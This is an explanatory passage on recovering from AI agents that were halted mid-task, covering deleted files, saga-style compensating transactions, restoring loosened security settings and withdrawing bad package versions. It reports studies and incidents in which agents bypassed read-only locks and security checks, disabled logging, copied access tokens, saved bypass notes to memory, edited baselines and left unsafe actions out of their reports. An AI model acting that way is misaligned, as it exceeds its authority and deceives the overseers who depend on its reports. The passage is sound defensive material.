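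Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something") that the script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The deletion also damaged the local Git history because it was stored in a folder inside the project. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes that the developer's original post is gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

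PocketOS's ordinary backups and this developer's Git history were both stored inside the thing the agent deleted. A backup is much safer somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach.

Without a backup, lost files may still be recoverable from the agent's logs, because coding agents often log the text of every file they read or write. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes how a developer used Claude Code's logs to rebuild a project in a few hours, recovering most files in full but not the Git history. Logs help less with files that the agent deleted without opening, which probably include most of the 48,218.

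Deleted files may also survive on the disk until something overwrites them. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a thread on Cursor's forum, the first advice to a user who had lost personal files was to stop saving or installing anything on that drive. Recovery programs work fairly well on older magnetic disks but seldom on solid-state drives, which usually clear deleted data on their own.

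## Offsetting a half-finished task with compensating transactions

Many of an agent's tasks run across several companies' systems, and no single backup covers them all. Suppose an agent booking a trip reserves a flight with one company and a hotel with another, but is stopped before it can reserve a car. Neither company will restore an old copy of its database to undo one customer's booking, so the operator has to cancel each booking with a separate compensating transaction.

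Database researchers worked out how to organise this kind of cleanup in the 1980s. Databases commonly lock the records that a transaction is using, so a transaction that takes hours can hold up many short ones. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting the long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a *saga*, so that other transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions offset the steps that did finish.

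### How a saga unwinds

A saga has steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and each step has its own compensation, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If the task fails after step *k*, the full sequence is:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, *C*ₖ₋₁, …, *C*₁

If the car reservation fails, *k* is 2, and the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. It starts with the newest step because later steps often depend on earlier ones, as a server depends on its network. According to Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a program doesn't always have to undo steps in exact reverse order and can sometimes undo several at the same time. The flight and the hotel don't depend on each other, so the operator might start with whichever is closer to its free-cancellation deadline.

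Some tasks have a step after which it is better to finish than to go back. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a reference page for software architects, calls this step the *pivot*. Every step before the pivot needs a compensation. The steps after it instead need to be safe to retry until they succeed. When a shop sells a kettle, for example, its program might:

1. Reserve a kettle from stock.
2. Charge the customer's card.
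3. Hand the parcel to the courier.
4. Mark the order as shipped.
5. Email the tracking number.

Handing over the parcel is the pivot, the step after which the program finishes the order instead of undoing it. If the charge fails before that, the program releases the kettle. If the program can't mark the order as shipped after it, the program keeps trying, because it makes no sense to refund a customer whose parcel is on its way. Cleaning up after a halted agent can therefore mean finishing its work. If someone stops the agent just after the courier leaves, an employee should mark the order as shipped and send the tracking number.

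The email comes last because nobody can take it back. arc42 lists sending emails and payouts too early as a common design error. If a shop tells a customer that their kettle has shipped before charging the card, and the bank refuses the charge, the shop has to send a second email correcting the first.

### How sagas fail

Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can act on results that a compensation later reverses. If the agent reserves the last kettle, another customer sees "sold out" and buys one elsewhere, and the shop has lost that sale even if the kettle is released two minutes later. Programs can reduce this problem by marking a record as pending, which warns other programs not to rely on it yet, or by reading a record again just before changing it.

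Compensations can also fail. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. The hotel's website may be down, or free cancellation may have ended at midnight. The usual response is to retry the compensation, which is safe only if it is idempotent, and to alert a person if it keeps failing.

It is less obvious what should happen to the remaining compensations. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service called Workflows for programs with many steps. *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows* (Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau) explains that when one compensation has used up its retries, the service stops running the others. This makes sense for a server and its network but not for the trip, where the flight should still be cancelled even if the hotel refuses to cancel. After a failed rollback,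 an operator should therefore check which earlier steps the service never tried to undo.

Compensation can also fail when a charge times out, the program compensates for it, and the charge then goes through after all. arc42 recommends testing that the result is still correct when a compensation arrives before the step it offsets. To pass this test, a payment service could record the reference number of each cancelled charge and reject any later charge that uses it.

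The step that failed may need compensating too. In an example from Kavitha and colleagues, a payment provider takes the money, but the step fails before returning the charge's ID. Cloudflare therefore also runs the failed step's compensation, which has to work without that ID. In the notation above, the program runs *C*ₖ₊₁ first, which does nothing if *T*ₖ₊₁ never took effect. Operators will probably need this after a halt, because a person who stops an agent has no reason to wait for the current step to finish.

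### What changes when someone stops the agent

In an ordinary saga, a program called the coordinator starts each step, detects failures and runs the compensations. If the agent is the coordinator, stopping it also stops the cleanup. The code for the compensations must therefore be outside the agent, like the action log.

Saga systems save their progress before each action, so that a coordinator restarted after a crash can continue or compensate. Operators usually want a crashed task to continue, so the system may resume it automatically. After a halt, that would restart the work the operator has just stopped. The saved record therefore needs a setting that makes a restarted coordinator compensate instead of continuing.

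Agents also choose their steps as they go, so a programmer can't write one compensation plan for the whole task in advance. Writing a compensation for each tool is more practical. Restate, a company whose software lets long-running programs survive crashes, publishes an example in which a travel-booking agent's hotel tool adds "cancel the hotel" to a list and then makes the booking. If the tool made the booking first, someone could kill the agent after the booking but before the cancellation was on the list. But listing the cancellation first means the list may include one for a booking that never happened, so the compensation has to handle that case.

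Revoking the agent's credentials can also disable the cleanup. If the compensating transactions use the agent's own key, revoking it blocks the hotel cancellation along with any new bookings. Before the agent starts work, the operator should set up a separate cleanup credential limited to actions such as cancelling and refunding.

That credential needs its own controls, because a faulty refund program can lose as much money as a faulty payment program. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, requires separate authorisation for every compensation. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, puts compensations through the same checks as any other proposed action. It also adds each compensation to the history as a new entry and does not allow a repair to delete or obscure the evidence that led to it.

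Little research covers cleanup after an agent has lost its access. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 provide any way to roll back, and none measures how well a system can undo a tool's outside effects once the agent's authority has lapsed.

### Cancelling and killing a task in Restate

Restate's software keeps a journal of each task outside the program that runs the task. According to Restate's *Managing Invocations*, an operator can *cancel* or *kill* a task using a web page or a typed command.

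Cancelling a task sends a signal that causes an error in the program the next time it waits for something, such as a reply from a hotel. Restate's *A remote control for your agents* explains that the program can catch this error and run its compensations. If the task is waiting for other tasks it called, the innermost ones compensate first, then the tasks that called them.

Killing a task ends it, and the tasks it is waiting for, without running any compensations. Restate describes this as a last resort. An employee who sees an agent making bad bookings might choose "kill" because it sounds faster, and would then have to cancel every booking by hand.

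Cancelling has limits too. In rare cases the cancellation does not take effect, and the operator has to repeat it. The agent's program contains the compensations, so it must be running to receive the signal and carry them out. If an employee has already shut down its server, cancelling can't work until the program is running again.

Neither command stops work that the task scheduled for later or sent off without waiting for a reply. If an agent schedules an email for 15:00 and an employee cancels the agent's task at 14:00, the compensations run, but the email still goes out at 15:00.

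Cloudflare's service also saves the history of completed steps, but it keeps the links to the compensation code in memory. If the service crashes, it rebuilds the links by rerunning the program from the beginning, using the saved results instead of repeating completed steps. An operator should therefore keep the program until the cleanup is over. Kavitha and colleagues say that rollback starts only when the workflow is about to fail, so an operator may want to test beforehand whether ending a workflow by hand triggers it.

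### Transactional systems for agents

Several research groups have adapted these ideas for agents. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives each step a compensating transaction and records completed steps in a permanent log outside the models. Chang and Geng compared this approach with four models working alone on four planning puzzles. In one puzzle, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident at 13:00 triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leave for the airport at 13:05, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that cleaned up from memory could make a similar mistake and try to undo a step that had never happened.

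Chang and Geng present their results as worked examples and give no success rates. One of the four models they tested, OpenAI's o1, found a workable plan without SagaLLM. All four are far behind current models, so the puzzles show why a log is useful but not how often today's models would need one.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs at most 20 commands and calculates how serious the fault is now:

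*μ* = *w*₁ × (alerts) + *w*₂ × (broken service guarantees) + *w*₃ × (unhealthy machines)

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive. If *μ* is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. In one example, a faulty software update raises *μ* from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can undo. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

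Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems, and the best other agent solved 6. STRATUS solved only 2 when it had a single attempt at each problem, and 3 when it could retry but did not undo its failed attempts first. The sample is small, but it suggests that half-finished repairs make a system harder to fix. Undoing an attempt restores the system exactly only if nobody else changes it in the meantime. STRATUS lets only one of its own agents make changes at a time, but at a real company, employees and other programs would also make changes.

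STRATUS carries out each command immediately and reverses it later if necessary. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds some actions back instead. An agent can reserve a hotel immediately, because it can cancel the reservation. When the agent tries to send a confirmation email, Atomix holds the email and reports it as queued. Atomix sends the email only after all the related steps have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

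Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated customer service tasks for a retailer. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a lost reply or a failed compensation. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue. Six other methods, including an ordinary saga, did so for between 0% and 7% of the tasks. The fault rate was deliberately extreme. At 30% per call, a task with ten calls has about a 3% chance of avoiding faults.

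Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the task did about as well as Atomix, at 53%, but restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. It can do this only if someone has already labelled the email tool as irreversible.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays changes to files as well. The agent works on a copy of the files, while its messages and other outside actions wait in an *outbox*. Cordon then checks the task as a whole and either puts the changes and actions into effect or discards them. In one test of 45 risky tasks, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 of these actions in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. This result is weak evidence about other risks, because the researchers built the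 tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for.

Their rollback test is more useful for cleanup. They ran 15 trials of scripted failures, undid each one and checked whether the work could continue. It could in all 15 trials with Cordon but in none with Git's restore command, which left a median of 73 differences, partly because Git had not been tracking the new files. Resetting the project and deleting untracked files worked in 12 trials but did not repair changed file permissions, so programmers who use Git to clean up after an agent would need to check those separately.

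An outbox is useful when an agent is stopped because the operator can delete unsent messages before anyone outside sees them. After a crash, if a command had started and Cordon can't determine how far it got, Cordon leaves the task for a person to review.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents that analyse data. Each transaction is one round in which the agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result. If the check fails, the system discards the round's changes, keeps them out of the agent's memory and tries again. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over leading agents, including Claude Code, on widely used benchmarks. These benchmarks test data analysis, so they do not show how well the system would offset a payment or a booking.

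In the experiment closest to a halt, Zhai and colleagues had users change their instructions while the agent was working. The agent finds its earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly reversed. It undoes that action and everything after it where possible, and keeps the earlier work. In 1,008 runs, starting again wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps as this method and gave results of similar quality. The published procedure undoes the oldest of these steps first, which could fail when later steps depend on earlier ones.

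| System | Where the researchers tested it | What starts an undo |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Planning puzzles, with no outside services | A change of circumstances, such as a traffic delay |
| STRATUS | Running software in emulated cloud systems | A repair that fails or makes the fault worse |
| Atomix | Mainly a simulated retailer, with further tests on websites and desktop programs | A failed step or a failed check |
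| Cordon | Constructed tasks in a commercial agent product | A rule violation or a scripted failure |
| Agentic Transaction | Data analysis benchmarks | A failed check of the agent's own work |
| Zhai and colleagues' system | Simulated tools | New instructions from the user |

None of these cases involve a person killing the agent partway through a step and leaving someone else to clean up. Atomix and Cordon keep their records outside the model, so they could probably continue after a halt, but these results don't measure how well they would do so.

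### Who should carry out the cleanup

*Fixed code* is the natural choice for steps that have a known compensation. Programmers can test it in advance, and it can run within seconds at any hour. The undo agent in STRATUS is really fixed code. It works through its list mechanically, and its designers call it "arguably not intelligent". *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also works from a log, and criticises SagaLLM for relying on prompts to a model, which can make things up. Zhu and colleagues found that simple written rules did as well as an elaborate planner, which also supports using fixed code.

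Fixed code follows the log even when circumstances have changed, so it would delete a test server that now supplies the photos on a company's website. It can also cause trouble when several agents have worked on the same systems. As *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. If one agent created a server and another deployed a program on it, deleting the server also takes down the program.

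A person can notice such things, call the hotel, and decide to finish a nearly completed task instead of reversing it. But people are slow. An employee can check 30 disputed orders in an hour, but not 12,000. People also make mistakes under pressure, especially with commands they rarely use.

A *second agent* is much faster than a person and more flexible than fixed code. It can read an unfamiliar log and suggest compensations for steps that nobody planned for. But it needs broad access and can leave behind effects of its own. If an attacker misled the first agent with instructions hidden in a document, and the log includes them, the second agent may follow them too. The small models in Zhu and colleagues' tests proposed many unsafe recovery actions, which a separate check had to block. Stronger models should do better, but it is still sensible to let the second agent read the records and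 draft a plan without being able to carry it out.

Restarting the halted agent can help the operator understand why it did something, because its conversation may explain this and a log of commands does not. But whatever made the operator stop the agent may still be in that conversation, and the agent may continue the original task or repeat a payment. Its account may also be false, as when Replit's agent said that a rollback was impossible. The operator can get most of the benefit by restarting the agent with no tools, asking it what it did, and checking its answers against the log.

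For most companies, the best arrangement is to have fixed code handle routine compensations and a second agent draft the rest. A person should decide whether to finish or undo the task, and approve the agent's drafts and anything irreversible.

### The online shop as a saga

The shop agent's main work can be treated as a saga with four steps. It created servers (*T*₁), issued an API key (*T*₂), deployed code that uses the key (*T*₃) and began sending 300 emails about refunds (*T*₄). An employee stopped it at 14:00, when 40 emails had gone out. Suppose the emails give the wrong refund amounts. The employee should work in this order:

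| Action | Step it offsets | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the queue, save a copy, and delete the 260 unsent emails | *T*₄ | Ten more go out every minute |
| Put the previous version of the code live, then repair the order records | *T*₃ | The new code needs the key and may need the servers |
| Disable the API key | *T*₂ | The live code no longer uses it |
| Move the product photos if the website still needs them, then remove the servers | *T*₁ | Nothing else depends on the servers now |
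| Send the 40 customers a correction | *T*₄ | The employee can work out the right amounts once the records are correct |

Disabling the key before replacing the code could stop orders, so it makes sense only if someone is already misusing the key. If the previous version of the code fails to start, the employee should leave the key and the servers alone until that version works, because the live code may still need them.

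Nothing can offset *T*₄ completely. Deleting the 260 waiting emails prevents further harm, but the other 40 customers have read the wrong amount, and some may have made plans for the money. A correction gives them the right amount but doesn't remove the first email. The correction is also irreversible, so the employee should send it last, after repairing the records. If it went out earlier and the amounts were wrong again, the customers would need a third email. If the error could hurt people while they wait, such as a wrong bank account number for payments, the employee should send a short warning immediately and the full correction later.

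An outbox that held the emails until an employee approved them would have let the shop check the amounts before any of the 300 emails went out. Releasing them automatically once the other steps had succeeded would not have helped, because sending the emails was the last step and the earlier ones had already succeeded.

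## Restoring weakened security settings

Treating the shop agent's work as a saga leaves out the database port that the agent opened to the internet at 13:20. The open port causes no visible problem in the shop. An agent can weaken security like this during ordinary work, without any attacker or bad intention.

### How an ordinary task loosens protection

Suppose an agent moves a reporting program to a new server. The program can no longer reach the database, because the firewall accepts connections only from the old server's address. The agent could add the new server's address to the firewall's list. It could also open the database's port to every address on the internet, which takes one command and works the first time.

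An agent may also weaken security settings to get past other obstacles. If it can't write to a folder, it may let every account write there. If a security check blocks a deployment, the agent may switch the check off. If log files fill a disk, it may turn off logging.

An error message rarely shows whether a restriction is deliberate. "Permission denied" appears whether someone protected a file on purpose or set its permissions wrongly, and fixing wrong permissions is often part of the agent's job.

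Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how much this ambiguity matters. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had three models each continue them, while a fourth played the user and simulated the computer's responses. A file the agent needed to edit was read-only. In 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model, the agent made the file writable or found another way to write the content.

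They then repeated the test with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the lock, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 sessions. Written rules are therefore worth having, but they don't stop every model, and they cover only the restrictions somebody thought to write down.

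### Why nobody notices

A restriction that is too loose is easy to miss because it causes no error, whereas one that is too tight stops something from working and someone complains. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) tested seven models on writing cloud templates and found that whether a template is secure is partly independent of whether it runs.

Automatic tests may not reveal the problem either. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied about 33,600 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents made to public projects. Of these, 2,383 changed the settings for building, testing and deploying the code. Automatic runs succeeded 75.6% of the time with such changes and 74.9% of the time without them. But these settings determine which checks run, so a run can succeed because the agent removed the check that would have failed. Ghaleb did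 not measure how often that happened.

The agent may not mention the change. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra tried to make a file writable and failed because the file had an extra lock. It removed the lock, described this as a routine repair, and continued for about sixty more messages without restoring the lock or mentioning that it had removed it.

### What researchers have measured

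The most detailed evidence comes from *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on simple tasks with simulated harmless errors, such as missing files, blocked web pages and refused permissions. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent responded with at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. Much of this behaviour was searching where the agent had no reason to look, contacting strangers or making false claims, which do not weaken security settings.

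Two of the study's categories are closer to weakened security. In the runs with GPT-5, changes to access controls came up 13 times, all in the 144 runs where the agent lacked permission or encountered a protected file. Weakened security on network connections came up 95 times in 624 runs involving the web. Both counts can include plans and failed attempts. Weakened connection security often lasts only for the command that uses it, so the rarer changes to access controls probably matter more for cleanup.

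Errors seem to trigger this behaviour. In 406 successful runs without errors, Jha and colleagues found only one case of medium severity and none of high severity. In their final reports to users, agents left out 41% of the unsafe actions they had successfully carried out.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 test runs on 500 ordinary tasks. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI went beyond what the user had authorised in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. The rate for OpenHands, which asks before continuing, was 0.2% to 4.5%. These rates cover every kind of unauthorised action, including deleting files, so the rate for unauthorised changes to security settings alone cannot be higher.

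Other studies examine the security of new cloud templates. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025), AI-written templates passed 75.3% of security policies, but only 8.4% passed every policy that applied to them. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises such studies for lacking a human comparison, which is needed to tell whether models are more careless than people. Studies of new templates also don't measure how often agents remove restrictions that were already working.

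There is much less evidence from real companies. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public incident reports for the security company Cyera and verified 344 cases of damage by agents. They put 59 incidents in a category for poor access control, bypassed safeguards and agents gaining extra privileges. The category is broad and includes an agent that moved a user's cryptocurrency between accounts. Halamish and Tokarev believe such incidents are heavily under-reported, because an unnoticed permission change may cause no visible harm until a later break-in.

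Anthropic and OpenAI have found such cases by monitoring agents inside their own companies. According to Lim and Neo, Claude Mythos 5 gave Git another name to get around a security check that blocked Git commands. GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job that the user had asked it only to keep alive.

Tests clearly show that agents often work around a refusal. This suggests that some agents leave ports open or logging turned off in real companies, but nobody seems to have counted how often.

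### Comparing the settings with a baseline

A *baseline* is a record of what a system's settings should be. It may consist of Terraform templates, a saved list of firewall rules and an export of every account's permissions. Without one, the operator may have to rely on memory. In *Incident Report*, Railway customer murphycrews describes how Railway's agent created an unnecessary storage area, overwrote the working credentials with references to it and deployed the change without asking. The agent then asked the user for the original credentials.

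With a baseline, the operator can work through these steps:

1. Save a copy of the current settings and logs as evidence.
2. Turn logging back on, so that it records the rest of the cleanup.
3. Compare the live settings with the baseline.
4. Review the agent's changes in the action log and the cloud provider's audit log, because the baseline may not cover every setting.
5. Restore the settings and test each restriction.

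If customer data is exposed to the internet, the operator should close the gap first. Saving a list of the current connections beforehand takes only a few seconds. Closing a port may not end connections that are already open, so the operator should end those separately.

| Area | What the agent may have changed | How to test the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Gave an account more access, or opened a folder to everyone | Try the forbidden action from an ordinary account |
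| Networks | Opened a port or removed a firewall rule | Try to connect from outside the company |
| Logging | Stopped a log, excluded some events or shortened how long the system keeps them | Do something harmless and find it in the log |
| Code-review rules | Removed the need for a second person's approval, or made a security check optional | Try to merge a harmless change without approval |

A large company may have thousands of permissions to review. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) sorts cloud permissions by what an attacker could do with them. It makes sense to start with permissions that let their holder gain more access, read stored passwords, or stop and delete logs, and to leave those that only let someone list resources until later.

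Some changes won't appear under the agent's name because a person made them at its suggestion. ITPro mentions a breach at Meta that occurred after a software engineer followed an agent's advice. The operator should ask colleagues whether they changed any settings on the agent's advice.

The agent's notes also need checking. In one of Jha and colleagues' tests, Claude Code bypassed a network block and saved instructions for doing so in its long-term memory, which later agents could read. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. If an operator restores the block but leaves those notes, another agent may soon use them to bypass it again.

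Before restoring a setting, the operator should check whether anything legitimate now depends on the looser version. For example, if the reporting program uses the open port, the operator can allow connections from that program's server and block all others.

The tests have to include actions that should fail. *NetArena* (2025), a set of test tasks for AI agents, includes repairing the network rules between parts of an online shop. A connectivity test checks whether the parts can communicate again. This is a good test of whether the shop works, but an agent could also pass it by removing every network rule. Testing the restriction requires trying a connection that the rules should block.

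A blocked connection can be misleading too, because the tester's own network may be blocking it. The operator should therefore test from a place that could reach the port while it was open. Testing each of the server's addresses also helps, because a firewall may close a port on one and leave it open on another.

### When the agent changed the baseline too

Suppose the shop's template sets the database port to closed. If the agent opens the port directly, comparing the live setting with the template shows the change. But if the agent edits the template and then applies it, both are "open" and the comparison shows no difference.

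An edited baseline template can also undo the repair. If an employee closes the port by hand but doesn't correct the template, the next deployment will reopen the port. The employee should still close it immediately, but should then correct the template before lifting the freeze on deployments.

Human review may not have caught the edit. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied pull requests that change both a program and the systems it runs on. Reviewers examined 73.4% of the requests written by people, compared with 53.1% and 36.2% in two collections of requests written by agents. The agent may also have weakened the review rules before submitting its change.

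The operator should compare the current baseline with a version from before the agent's first change, stored where the agent couldn't alter it. Every difference needs an explanation from a person who wanted that change. An approval in the records isn't enough if the agent could have changed who was allowed to approve.

Like any backup, that older copy is safe only if the agent's credentials don't grant access to it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with enough access might take on a backup administrator's role or edit its own access rules.

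If no trustworthy copy exists, the operator can check the settings against fixed rules, such as "no database accepts connections from the whole internet". Programs called scanners do this automatically. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a method for checking AI-written repairs to cloud templates, records every rule a template fails before the repair and uses that list to find new failures afterwards. A count of failures can miss new ones. If a template fails rules A and B before an agent works on it and rules B and C afterwards, the total is still two even though C is new.

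The agent may also have changed the scanner's settings. For example, it may have added an exception to a rule that was blocking a deployment, so the operator should run the scanner with a copy of the rules that the agent has not changed.

### The 100 minutes when the port was open

The shop's employee closes the database port at 15:00. It has been open for 100 minutes, 60 of them after the halt.

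Automated programs constantly search the internet for open ports, so the employee should treat the whole period as a possible intrusion. An open port is not proof of one, because a stranger would normally still need a password or a flaw in the database software. The employee should check:

- **Connections.** The database and network logs may show which addresses connected between 13:20 and 15:00, including failed attempts to log in.
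- **Passwords.** A database with no password, or with a default or leaked one, was open to anyone who found the port.
- **Data that left.** If an unknown address logged in, the records of its requests and the amount of data sent may show what it copied.
- **Changes to the database.** An intruder may have added an account, a scheduled job or false records.
- **Stored secrets.** The operator should replace any keys or passwords that an intruder could have read in the database.
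- **Connected systems.** An intruder may have moved from the database to other servers, so the search of their logs has to continue past 15:00.

If these checks show that someone got in, closing the port won't remove them, and the shop may have to rebuild the affected systems.

A possible intrusion also means the earlier repair of the shop's orders may be wrong. The employee restored them from a copy made just before 13:40, when the port had already been open for nearly 20 minutes. If an intruder changed an address at 13:30, the restored orders would contain the false one. The employee should compare the restored orders with a copy from 13:19 and check every difference against what customers and staff did in between.

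All of this depends on the logs. Suppose the agent also turned off the database's connection log at 13:25 because the disk was nearly full, and the employee turned it back on at 14:50. The log then covers only 15 of the 100 minutes, and even if it shows no suspicious connections, there could have been some in the other 85.

Other records may fill part of the gap. The cloud provider may have its own record of network traffic, and the bill may show an unusual amount of data leaving the database. These can show a connection or a large transfer, but usually not which customers' details were transferred. A small transfer could easily go unnoticed among the shop's normal traffic.

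If the gap remains, the employee should record the result as "unknown" rather than "no intrusion found". It is then safest to replace every secret that was in the database and plan for the possibility that someone copied the customer data.

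## Withdrawing code from package registries

The shop can close its own database port, but it can't remove version 2.4.1 of its package from the computers of people who have downloaded it. It can only get the package registry to stop offering that version, which mainly protects people who haven't installed it yet. People who already have it need a warning and a corrected version.

### How a published version spreads

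A *dependency* is a package that a program needs in order to work. Programmers often accept a range of versions, such as 2.4.0 up to 3.0, and the installer picks the newest one that fits. If an agent publishes 2.4.1 at 13:45, a company that rebuilds its program at 13:50 may get it.

A package's dependencies can have dependencies of their own. Suppose a package for printing receipts uses the shop's package, and a restaurant's till program uses the receipt package. The restaurant can end up with version 2.4.1 of the shop's package even though nobody there has heard of the shop.

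A *lock file* lists the exact version of every package a project uses, so that each new installation gives the same result. A project that locked 2.4.0 last week will not install 2.4.1, but one that updated its lock file at 14:00 will keep installing 2.4.1 until somebody updates the file again.

Copies also build up outside the registry. npm is the main registry for JavaScript, and npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* warns that other people run several thousand mirrors of it. According to Sonatype's *Can I change, modify, delete, remove, or update a component on Central?*, the usual tools for Java also keep a local copy of each version they download and reuse it without going back to the registry.

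Some packages run a script during installation, so harmful code can act before anyone uses the package. PyPI (2026), the main registry for Python, describes such malware in releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, and of a library from the communications company Telnyx. The malware collected credentials and sent them to a remote server, so the attacker would still have them after the package was uninstalled.

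Projects are less likely to install a bad version if they wait before updating. GitHub's Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to programmers, now waits at least three days after a release before suggesting it, according to SecurityWeek's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Boost Supply Chain Security*. If a publisher withdraws a bad version within hours, projects that update only through Dependabot should never get it.

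### Why registries restrict deletion

In March 2016 a programmer removed a package called left-pad from npm. It was only a few lines of code that added characters to the start of a piece of text, but many other packages depended on it. Programs that used those packages could no longer be built, even though their owners had changed nothing and many had probably never heard of left-pad.

npm apologised for failing to protect its users. It kept deletion, because there are good reasons to delete a package, but let publishers remove a version by themselves only in its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if any other package depended on the version, according to InfoQ's *Npm Updates Policy on Removing Packages* (2016). npm later extended the period to 72 hours. In 2020 it also began to allow some later deletions without staff involvement, since requests to delete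 packages were among the most common that its support team received, as npm (2020) explains.

Deleting a whole package can also let somebody else take its name. DevClass' *PyPi repository vulnerable to deleted package hijack, say researchers* describes a test in which researchers published a different package under a deleted name, and the installer presented it to existing users as an ordinary update. The researchers found more than 22,000 names that an attacker could have taken over. PyPI's staff routinely block a package's name when they remove it for being malicious, but not when its owner deletes it, according to *Lock the Ghost* (2026) by CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team. An operator should therefore withdraw the bad version and keep the project.

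### What each registry allows

Registries have milder options than deletion. On npm, a publisher can *deprecate* a version, which leaves it available but shows a warning to everyone who downloads it. Other registries let publishers *yank* a version, which hides it from most new installations without deleting it. *PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019) proposed yanking for Python so that publishers could withdraw a file without breaking projects that need exactly that version.

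| Registry | Deletion by the publisher | Milder option |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Within 72 hours if no other package on npm depends on it; later only if it also had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and has a single owner | Deprecate: people can still install it but see a warning |
| PyPI (Python) | At any time | Yank: installers skip the release unless a project asks for exactly that version |
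| crates.io (Rust) | Whole packages only: within 72 hours, or later if the package has a single owner, fewer than 500 downloads for each month since publication, and no dependents | Yank: new projects can't select the version, but existing lock files still work |
| Maven Central (Java) | Never | None; the publisher releases a corrected version |
| Go module proxy (Go) | Never on request | Retract: the publisher releases a new version that marks the bad one, and Go's tools then hide it |

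PyPI is the most permissive of the five. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed limiting deletion there, but it was withdrawn in September 2025 because the process for changing Python's standards didn't seem the right place to set PyPI's policy. *crates.io* (Bieniek, 2025) explains that the Rust registry's limits are meant to prevent abuse and the accidental deletion of widely used packages.

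Maven Central and the Go proxy generally keep published code available so that other people's software that depends on it keeps working. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, promises in *Immutability of Published Components* to keep supplying each version exactly as its author published it. The Go proxy keeps copies of most releases, even if the author deletes the original project. Sonatype's draft *Central Approved Remediation for Emergencies (CARE) Policy* covers emergencies in which the usual maintainers can't act quickly enough. An approved outsider could then publish a corrected version under the package's existing name, but the faulty version would stay available.

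Yanking can break programs too. In an example from Rust's *cargo-yank(1)*, the package bar needs version 1.5 of the package foo, and 1.5.0 is the only version that fits. If foo's maintainers yank 1.5.0, nobody can use bar in a new project. The maintainers can avoid this by publishing a compatible 1.5.1 before they yank 1.5.0.

An agent that can publish new versions may also be able to add files to old ones. A PyPI release can contain several files for different kinds of computer, and until recently a publisher could add more at any time. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, so that someone with a stolen publishing token can't add malicious code to a version that people have trusted for years. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known case of this attack and advises users not to rely on the limit yet. After stopping an agent that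 had a publishing token, the operator should check the files in every release, starting with the most recent.

### Deleted files that people can still download

Deleting a release from PyPI removes it from the index that installers consult, but usually not from PyPI's storage. CERT.at tested this by publishing a package, adding it to a project's lock file and then deleting it from PyPI. An ordinary installation then failed, but the package manager uv still installed the package because its lock file records the direct address of each file. The three other package managers in the test checked the index first.

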